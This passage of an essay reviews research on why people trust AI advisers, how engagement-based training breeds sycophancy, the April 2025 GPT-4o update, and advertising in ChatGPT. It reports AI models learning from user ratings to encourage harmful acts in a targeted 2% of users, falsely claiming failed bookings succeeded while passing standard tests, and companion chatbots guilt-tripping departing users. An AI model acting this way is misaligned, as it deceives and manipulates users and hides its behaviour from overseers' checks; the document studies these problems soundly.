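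Labels on written messages have had little effect either. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The AI label could therefore have raised or lowered the messages' effect by up to about a fifth.

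*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found much the same in conversation. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points among people who talked to an unlabeled chatbot and by 13.1 among those whose chatbot carried an AI label. Nearly 98% of the second group remembered the label, but it did not significantly increase their persuasion knowledge. People chatting with a bot probably already know what it is, and the label does not show who profits.

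These experiments rule out a large boost from the AI label itself, but perceived disinterestedness could still have an effect, because a label changes several beliefs at once. If people think an AI is less biased than an expert but also less wise, the effects of these beliefs may cancel out, as they seemed to do with the fact-checkers. And nobody told participants that the human expert stood to earn anything, so the expert may have seemed disinterested too.

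*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the AI seemed less neutral than a human. The final sample was 554 people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, who each debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with the same chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the deception, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only in office hours. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and 13 among those who thought they were talking to a human.

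Participants rated the supposed human 0.68 points more neutral on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of neutrality went with a further 5.65-point drop in confidence. The product, 3.8 points, is about two-thirds of the human label's advantage. This fits the premise that people are persuaded more by an adviser who seems neutral, but it contradicts the assumption that the AI always seems more neutral. The evidence for the premise is only correlational. Participants rated neutrality after the debate, and people who have just changed their minds may judge the other side more kindly. Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group.

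### Trusting an adviser less and following it as much

Most of these experiments compare how far people's views moved, but some also compare how much people said they trusted the adviser, and the two measures often give different results. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people everyday dilemmas with advice. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Some participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT and others thought it came from a philosopher with a PhD. They rated the philosopher as more reliable and, when the advice was unselfish, as more trustworthy. But the advice affected their judgements about equally whichever source they thought it came from.

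In a second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI called AdviceAI questions. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless answers. It told one person with idle teammates, for example, to try daily interpretive dance and buy potted plants. People rated the useless advice at −33 and the useful advice at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50. AdviceAI then gave both groups the same sensible advice about a dilemma. This advice was just as persuasive to people who had received useless answers, though given the margin of error, AdviceAI could have lost up to about a fifth of its influence with them.

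People apparently judged the advice itself rather than the adviser's record. A third experiment, with 663 people, suggests that they were not weighing the reasons for the advice. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to everyone. It gave some people good reasons, only restated the dilemma to others, and told the rest that laptops become sentient and that aliens watch for fair sales. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while the absurd ones pushed people about 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues think people check only whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it.

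These experiments varied the adviser's identity and competence, and nobody stood to profit from the answer, but they show that a large difference in stated trust can leave influence almost unchanged. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result. Participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Warning them about its flattery changed their opinion of it but not its effect on them.

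Persuasion can also change more than trust does. The strongest warning about political bias cut persuasion by more than a quarter but lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed most of the warning's effect.

The gap has several plausible explanations. People rate an adviser in general but make a decision based on one piece of advice, which may look fine on its own. A shopper who distrusts a chatbot can still use information from it, such as the fact that one vacuum cleaner is twice as heavy as another. People may also resist an adviser by arguing with it, as the partisans did, without deciding that it is untrustworthy in general.

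Studies that ask people what they would do are inconclusive. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated advice written by ChatGPT as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they knew its source. They were also less inclined to recommend following it, but a recommendation is a stated opinion and doesn't show how they would act. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, the source of health advice affected how credible people found it and whether they would take it, but not how politically biased they thought it was. Something other than perceived political bias, perhaps competence, must explain the effect.

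All this weakens the premise that people follow advice more when they trust it more. Findings that people rate an AI's sales messages as more credible than a salesperson's are therefore weak evidence that they will buy more. Beliefs about motives may also affect decisions through something other than what people would call trust.

### How much the arguments do by themselves

The main rival explanation is that an AI persuades people through the amount and quality of its arguments. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Robb Willer and his colleagues tested the arguments alone by not telling readers who had written them. AI-written messages on policies such as a smoking ban were about as persuasive as messages by ordinary people. Beliefs about an AI's motives cannot explain that result, since readers didn't know an AI was involved. The study didn't test whether seeming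 disinterested would make an AI more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI or a human. The humans included world champion debaters who had prepared for weeks and could win £1,000. The AI moved opinions on British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

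The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length. Against debaters who had since trained with the AI, its advantage fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). If the AI had persuaded people mainly by seeming to have no agenda, it should have kept some advantage even with short replies. The limit may also have reduced the advantage by making the AI seem more human. But Boissin and colleagues found that a more human-like style made no difference to persuasion, so the loss of information is the more likely cause.

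More information doesn't always help. After training, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive. In the moral dilemmas, a recommendation with good reasons had no more effect than a bare one. Whether information helps may depend on the subject. Someone with a vague opinion on a policy can learn a lot from a dense reply, while someone deciding whether to keep a promise to an uncle already knows the relevant facts.

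Product advice combines information with claims the buyer has to take on trust. A chatbot can list the features of ten vacuum cleaners, but a buyer cannot easily check which will last. The belief that the chatbot has nothing to gain could therefore matter more in product advice than in a debate about policy. However, the bank's chatbot steered investments just as much when people knew of its interest, so this is far from certain.

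The two explanations are also compatible. Evidence can persuade only people who are willing to consider it, and the partisans who thought ChatGPT was against them spent more of the conversation arguing. Perceived disinterestedness might therefore work mainly by making people less likely to argue against good evidence. That would explain why the warning removed only a minority of the persuasive effect, and why a label that gives people no reason to argue makes so little difference.

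### Choosing whom to ask

All of these experiments assigned people an adviser instead of letting them choose one, as they do in ordinary life. The belief that an AI has no stake may affect which adviser people choose more than it affects how they respond to the advice. For example, the woman with the vacuum cleaners went home and asked a chatbot because she suspected the clerk.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, offer weak evidence that people consult AI partly because they see it as disinterested. They asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge. The students chose an adult 35% of the time and an AI 28% of the time, and those who trusted people less were more likely to choose the AI. The researchers suggest that distrust of humans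 sends people to an AI that seems more neutral or competent. However, they didn't measure whether the students saw it as neutral, and the sample is very small. If the pattern is real, perceived disinterestedness could give a provider many more users to influence, even if it made each conversation no more persuasive.

### An experiment that would isolate the belief

None of these studies changes only what people believe about the adviser's stake. To test that belief alone, researchers could tell everyone that they were talking to the same AI and give everyone the same recommendation with the same reasons. One group would learn that the provider earns a commission if they choose product A, a second would learn that it earns the same whatever they choose, and a third would learn nothing about money. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers could actually pay the commission in the first group.

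The third group would show what people assume by default. If they assume the AI is disinterested, they should follow its advice as often as people who know it has no stake, and more often than the first group, who know about the commission. The difference between the third group and the first would then measure how much the belief adds. If the third group instead followed the advice only as often as the first, users would already be discounting it for a possible commission.

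Participants should choose between real products with their own money at risk, and rate their trust only afterwards. The researchers should also ask them who they thought would profit, since some will have ignored or disbelieved what they were told. Repeating the experiment with a human adviser would show whether people discount advice less when the commission goes to an AI's provider than when it goes to a person. Letting some participants pick their adviser would show whether beliefs about who profits also affect whom they ask.

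Such an experiment would have to be large. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between labels. If the belief accounted for 28% of a 10-point shift, as political neutrality might, the effect would be 2.8 points, just below what their study could reliably detect. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a 1-point effect would take about 13,500 people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* comes closer to testing motives than the label experiments do, because it also told some people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. According to its subtitle, this reduced persuasion. But an adviser can want to persuade someone without earning anything from it, as a doctor does when she urges a patient to stop smoking.

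## How training can reward keeping users engaged

The worry about perceived disinterestedness also depends on someone's interest actually shaping the advice. For most assistants, the obvious candidate is the provider's interest in frequent use, which brings in more money from subscriptions and adverts. Engagement optimisation means training, selecting or tuning a system to raise measures of use, such as return visits or time spent. It can change an assistant's advice even if nobody writes an instruction like the one that favoured vacuum cleaner A.

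Training can reward keeping users engaged in three ways. A provider can use its customers' ratings as a reward in training, reward long conversations or return visits directly, or build several versions and release the one that people use most.

### Ratings from users

A provider with millions of customers can train its model on their ratings as well as those of paid raters, most simply by using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. It trains the model on the rated conversations, releases the new version and collects ratings again. Users often rate an answer before they can know whether the advice was good, so training rewards answers that please them, even if those answers mislead them. This happens even though engagement is not an explicit target of the training.

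Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of repeatedly training a model on user ratings. Other language models played the users and rated the replies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. After each round, the researchers trained the model on conversations with especially high or low ratings, then started again. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it more highly if it supported them. In another, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error.

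Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use and violence, and told users that failed bookings had gone through. Sometimes it tried to put users off travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. When users asked political questions, it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

The simulated therapy clients were designed to reward bad advice, which most real clients presumably would not do. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of the clients rewarded it. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those clients and to give appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It identified them from cues in their background information, such as signs that a client depended heavily on the therapist.

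Suppose that 2 clients in 100 give +1 for encouragement and −1 for caution, and the other 98 do the opposite. A model that cautions everyone scores 96, and one that encourages everyone scores −96. A model that encourages only the 2 who want it and cautions the rest scores 100. Training for a higher score therefore favours a model that tells the clients apart, even though nobody asked it to.

Ordinary tests would probably miss such a model. With 2% of clients susceptible, its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the original model. When the researchers let a model trained this way write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model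 worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

The experiment's models were tiny by current standards, but larger Google models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. The experiment shows what a reward based on users' ratings can produce, but it included no real users, so it can't measure how often commercial assistants behave this way.

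### Rewards for staying and returning

A provider can also reward use directly, without relying on ratings. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai Research did this. Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The paper describes engagement and entertainment as the critical property to optimise in such chatbots.

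The researchers labelled millions of past replies according to what the user did next. One scheme counted a reply as good if the user continued the conversation, and another if the user did not press the button to request a different reply. They then trained a small reward model to predict these labels. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. This favoured replies likely to keep users talking or satisfied, without changing the chatbot.

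Irvine and colleagues compared three such reward models in a 30-day live trial. The table shows the change in each measure relative to users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

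These are relative changes, so a 30% increase would raise a return rate from 10% to 13%. Rewarding continued conversation lengthened conversations the most but increased return visits the least. Rewarding replies that users accepted barely lengthened conversations but roughly doubled the gain in return visits. A provider that rewards engagement can therefore get quite different chatbots depending on how it measures engagement.

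Chai's usual procedure favoured reward models that produced longer conversations. The researchers first compared conversation lengths in trials of about twelve hours. If a reward model beat the previous best, they gave it a slower 30-day trial. They explain that return rates are hard to measure because the same users must keep the same chatbot for the whole period.

Most of Chai's users presumably wanted entertainment, so a longer conversation may be better for them. For someone who wants advice about a vacuum cleaner, extra length is mostly a waste of time. The study shows that rewarding a chatbot for use increases use among real people at scale, but it doesn't show that general-purpose assistants have the same kind of reward.

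### Releasing the version that brings people back

In an A/B test, a company gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Software companies routinely use these tests to decide which changes to release. When the product is a language model, the tests can shape its character even if engagement played no part in training.

New versions of a model differ in many small ways, some of them accidental. An update that improves a model's coding might also make it slightly more flattering, or more likely to end its answers with a question. If the company keeps whichever version brings more people back, it also keeps the traits that brought them back, whether or not it knows what they are.

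In an invented example, version A of an assistant gives a helpful answer to 80% of requests, and 60% of its users return within a week. Version B is helpful 78% of the time, but 62% of its users return. A company that chooses between versions by return visits will release B. If ten such changes add up, the assistant will be helpful 60% of the time and 80% of its users will return, even though nobody trained it to become less helpful and each release looked like a success by the company's measure.

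The changes might not accumulate so steadily, because a later update could undo an earlier one or the easy gains could run out. And if the more helpful version usually brings more people back too, most updates released under the same rule will be improvements. The rule does harm only when the version that brings more people back is the less helpful one.

When a change makes users return more often but makes answers less helpful, the company is likely to notice the gain more easily than the loss. With 10,000 users in each group, the difference in return rates has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a 2-point increase stands out clearly. Helpfulness is slower to measure because somebody has to judge each answer. If experts grade 500 answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so a 2-point loss could easily be chance.

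A minimum standard of helpfulness would be useful only if the company set it carefully. If the company rejected any version more than 3 points less helpful than the one it would replace, all ten updates would pass. If it instead compared each version with the original version A, the second update would fail because it would be 4 points less helpful.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case involves GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained of absurd flattery. In one user example collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

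OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on a mix of reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

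The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. According to OpenAI, the standard tests generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models included avoiding it. The company weighed the users' positive response against the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

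For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. They report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions of ChatGPT on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

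In both accounts, good results with users outweighed the reviewers' doubts, but the accounts differ on two points. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but only the employees say that the update raised return visits. OpenAI also says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while the employees describe a discussion of the problem before the release. These could both be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the employees' version suggests a clearer warning.

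In either version, OpenAI used users' approval twice, as a reward in training and then as a reason to choose this candidate. Neither account says that OpenAI rewarded return visits directly, or that anyone wanted a flattering model. The episode is therefore good evidence that a provider can produce sycophancy by accident while trying to please its users.

The episode is also evidence that obvious flattery can hurt a provider. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday to reduce the flattery and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day. Subtler flattery may last longer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also one that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding. In August 2025 the company replaced it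 with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate whatever users said.

OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good. That last promise addresses the weakness illustrated by the invented example. But as Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025, OpenAI had given only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

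### Whether users see flattery as bias

If users recognised sycophancy as a sign of the provider's interest, they could discount it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether they do, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

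In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more. They rated its moral qualities, such as integrity and goodwill, which come close to motive trust, 9% higher, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

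Many of these people described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that such comments were about equally common whether or not the chatbot took the person's side. Neither chatbot was objective, because the researchers had told both in advance what to conclude.

The wording of the answers may explain why people did not notice. Stanford University (2026) reports that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and usually expressed their approval in neutral, academic language. One user asked whether it had been wrong to pretend to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this behaviour "unconventional" and said it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

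Another of the experiments suggests that flattery is more powerful when its source seems objective. In it, 801 participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. The supportive reply had a larger effect on those who thought its source more objective. The researchers measured this belief but didn't manipulate it, so it may not have caused the difference. Participants also trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, as in the earlier experiments with labels.

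People do become suspicious of heavy flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either moved towards their opinion or stayed balanced, and either kept a neutral tone or paid many compliments. Moving towards a person's opinion made the chatbot seem more authentic and increased trust when its tone was neutral, but had the opposite effect when it paid compliments. Sun and Wang suggest that agreement and compliments together may activate persuasion knowledge, people's awareness of how others try to persuade them. If so, a provider that selects for trust would tend to remove the compliments and keep the agreement, which is more likely to mislead someone who wants advice.

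### How much flattery users want

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) give reasons to be less worried in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,510 people to make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one with an extra instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning.

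The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings who used it made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who decided alone. It also made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think it gave people enough new information to outweigh its bias. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect in either direction, so the extra flattery cancelled out the benefit but did not push people further towards their original view. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart.

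Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. About 65% of participants chose to keep the chatbot they had just used, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to do so if it was the more sycophantic one. That difference was only marginally significant, but a company that went by this measure would have no reason to release the more flattering version.

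This result may differ from Cheng and colleagues' finding of a higher intention to return because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with one that told people they had behaved badly, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People may like a moderate amount of agreement. If so, selecting models by users' preferences would make them more agreeable only up to that level, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that their results fit companies having already reached it. How harmful that level is probably depends on the subject. An investor can still learn from a chatbot that is a little too agreeable, but someone who has wronged a friend may mainly need to be told that they did.

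Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models from eight companies, using the same opening messages. Every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, but they found no clear increase in sycophancy among models released since 2024. This is the broadest recent evidence that competition has not been making models steadily more flattering. But the test covered only each model's first reply to standard messages, so it would miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation or that appears only with a few susceptible users, as in the experiment with therapy clients.

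### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companies that run apps offering friendship or romance have a particularly strong reason to keep people talking, because most of the apps' income depends on use. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what happens when someone tries to leave. Many users say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, which shows exactly when they are about to go. Of about 21,000 conversations on one wellness app, 11.5% included a farewell, and farewells were more common in longer conversations.

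The researchers had GPT-4o chat briefly with chatbots on six popular companion apps and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases, the chatbot answered with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so early. Others appealed to the user's curiosity, for instance by mentioning a selfie and asking whether the user wanted to see it.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The replies also made them more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. A company might therefore keep these replies if it counted messages over a day, but drop them if it counted the users it still had after a month.

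The audit cannot show how the chatbots came to answer this way. Their makers may have written the tactics into the instructions, or the chatbots may have learned them from a reward for longer conversations or from their training text. Irvine and colleagues, for example, had trained Chai's chatbot on novels, in which characters often beg each other to stay. Whatever the cause, a provider that measures only time spent has little reason to remove such replies.

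People ask AI companions for advice about their lives. When a user asks one whether to go out with friends tonight, its provider may gain if she stays in and keeps chatting.

### What return visits measure

Providers can reply that people return to a product because it is useful. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries in 2025 that the company wants to help users reach their goals, and that it tracks whether they return as evidence that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Chai's researchers say openly that they optimise for engagement, which they treat as a measure of how much people enjoy the app.

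Some evidence suggests that a provider can bring people back by building a better model, which a rule based on return visits would reward. At Chai, rewarding replies that users accepted increased return visits more than rewarding long conversations did. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o, and they rated it more useful.

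But good advice can also end the need for more. If one assistant settles a question about a vacuum cleaner in one visit and another takes three, the second gets more return visits but serves its users worse. Heavy use can also be a warning sign. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and MIT that found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

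The study led OpenAI's safety researchers to suggest that ChatGPT encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. According to three employees, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not take up the idea until months later. It has since added such reminders. In October 2025, an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Making ChatGPT more useful could help meet that goal, but so could giving people other reasons to come back.

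Better data could show whether users return because the advice is useful or for some other reason. A provider could ask a random sample of users, some days after a conversation, whether their problem was solved and whether they would follow the advice again. The sample would have to include people who never came back, because some of them left satisfied. The provider could also have outside experts grade answers from both versions in an A/B test without knowing which version wrote them. If the version with more return visits also solves more problems and gets better grades, usefulness is a good explanation for the visits. If return visits rise while the other measures stay flat or fall, something else is bringing people back.

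Knowing why users return would also help. People who bring new kinds of task have probably found the assistant useful, while those who keep asking for reassurance about the same quarrel may not have. Providers should also look separately at the users whose time on the product rises most, since an average could hide serious harm to 2% of users. Providers could collect most of this data, but outsiders cannot check what they do with it. Georgetown Law noted that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had not disclosed the internal benchmarks it used to decide when to release a new version.

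## How advertising and sponsorship reach an assistant's answers

A provider that wants return visits usually doesn't care which vacuum cleaner a user buys, but a manufacturer does. Companies now pay to appear beside AI answers, and shops and banks run their own assistants. Someone may therefore gain from a particular recommendation, as well as from the time a user spends in the conversation.

### How assistants earn money

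Subscriptions give a provider the weakest reason to favour one product over another, since it gains from worse advice only if that advice keeps people subscribed. But some subscribers may still see ads. ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, costs $8 a month in the United States. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, Go users may see ads just as free users do, while users on more expensive plans see none. Free users can switch ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose features such as image generation.

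Advertising brings in money when users see or click on ads. In *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI tells advertisers that they can reach people as they "explore, compare, and decide". A provider paid this way gains when an answer leaves the user still shopping. If a chatbot tells a woman that a new filter would fix her old vacuum cleaner, she is worth less to advertisers than if it suggests five new models. *Advertising Will Change AI* argues that the advertiser becomes a second customer, the one with "the real money", and that developers start to serve the advertiser's needs instead of the user's. This isn't inevitable, because advertisers pay for an audience and bad answers could drive it away.

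A provider can also take a commission on sales. DesignRush quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying he would never take money to change a product's placement but would be happy to charge "like a 2% affiliate fee" on purchases made through ChatGPT's research tool. Charging every seller the same percentage removes the reason to favour one seller over another at the same price. The provider would still earn £8 on a £400 machine, £4 on a £200 machine and nothing if the user kept her old one, so it would have an incentive to recommend the more expensive machine and a stronger one to recommend buying something. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of commissions, if a bad match costs the adviser £50, the £4 difference between the machines means the adviser recommends the more expensive one when the probability that it is the better match is at least 46%, rather than 50%.

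Assistants run by sellers have the clearest conflict of interest. A travel site or bank typically takes a model from a developer and writes its system prompt, making the company the assistant's "operator". *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 websites already run third-party chatbot plugins, many of them for customer service. An operator gains when its assistant steers a customer to its own product over a better one elsewhere. Customers can see which company's site they are on but not the instructions it has given the assistant.

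### Advertising in ChatGPT

Microsoft already had ads in its Copilot assistant before OpenAI announced them for ChatGPT, as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* points out. OpenAI's Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard in May 2024 that ads would be a "last resort". In December 2025 the company postponed them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. It announced them on 16 January 2026.

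According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test began on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) note in *Just Ask for a Table* that the pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. OpenAI didn't explain how it measured trust. The reported lack of impact may mean that users saw the ads were separate from the answers, or simply that they didn't connect the two.

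Ads are now common when people ask about things to buy. In *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, Deda (2026) analysed 50,006 commercial prompts that her company, SE Ranking, put to ChatGPT in the United States on 23 July. Ads appeared under 25.94% of the answers, compared with 29.45% for the same prompts in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. SE Ranking sells tools for tracking such ads, so it has an interest in the subject. Ads are much more common in some kinds of conversation, as Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*.

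*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the audit they carried out with Ro Encarnación. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups, and held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, fewer than three per hundred conversations. SE Ranking found a far higher rate, perhaps because it asked only commercial questions.

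Accounts linked to lower incomes were more likely to get ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income was associated with 2% lower odds of seeing one. At that rate, an account linked to an income $50,000 higher would have roughly a third of the odds (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The audit can't explain this pattern and doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer people on purpose. It found no significant relationship with race, but the sample was too small to rule one out. People on the more expensive plans see no ads, which presumably widens the gap in ad exposure between rich and poor users.

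### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) contains the fullest set of promises. OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers, that it will always label ads and keep them separate, and that it will keep conversations private from advertisers. It also says that users will always have some way to avoid ads, and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Its help page adds that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that, by default, ChatGPT can't see the ads on a user's screen. If so, the model can't adjust an answer to suit the ad below it. However, the ad system does use the conversation to choose an ad.

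Google has committed to less. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google insisted it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. This doesn't rule out future ads, and it doesn't cover Google's search products, which do carry ads with AI answers. Anthropic went further in a Super Bowl campaign, described by Forrester, with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". But even an assistant without ads can serve a sponsor, because a shop that builds its own assistant on Claude can instruct it to favor one.

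OpenAI has revised several of its advertising terms since January, though none of the changes affects its promise about answers. It first said that ads could not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health". Its help page now excludes "personal health" and lets some health and finance companies advertise. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) counts four changes to the rules between March and August. SE Ranking found ads under 28.69% of ChatGPT's answers to healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode, although commercial questions about healthcare may not count as personal health. In February, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first, but it now also considers advertisers' bids. In October, it confirmed that it was testing ads that appear while users wait for a reply (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

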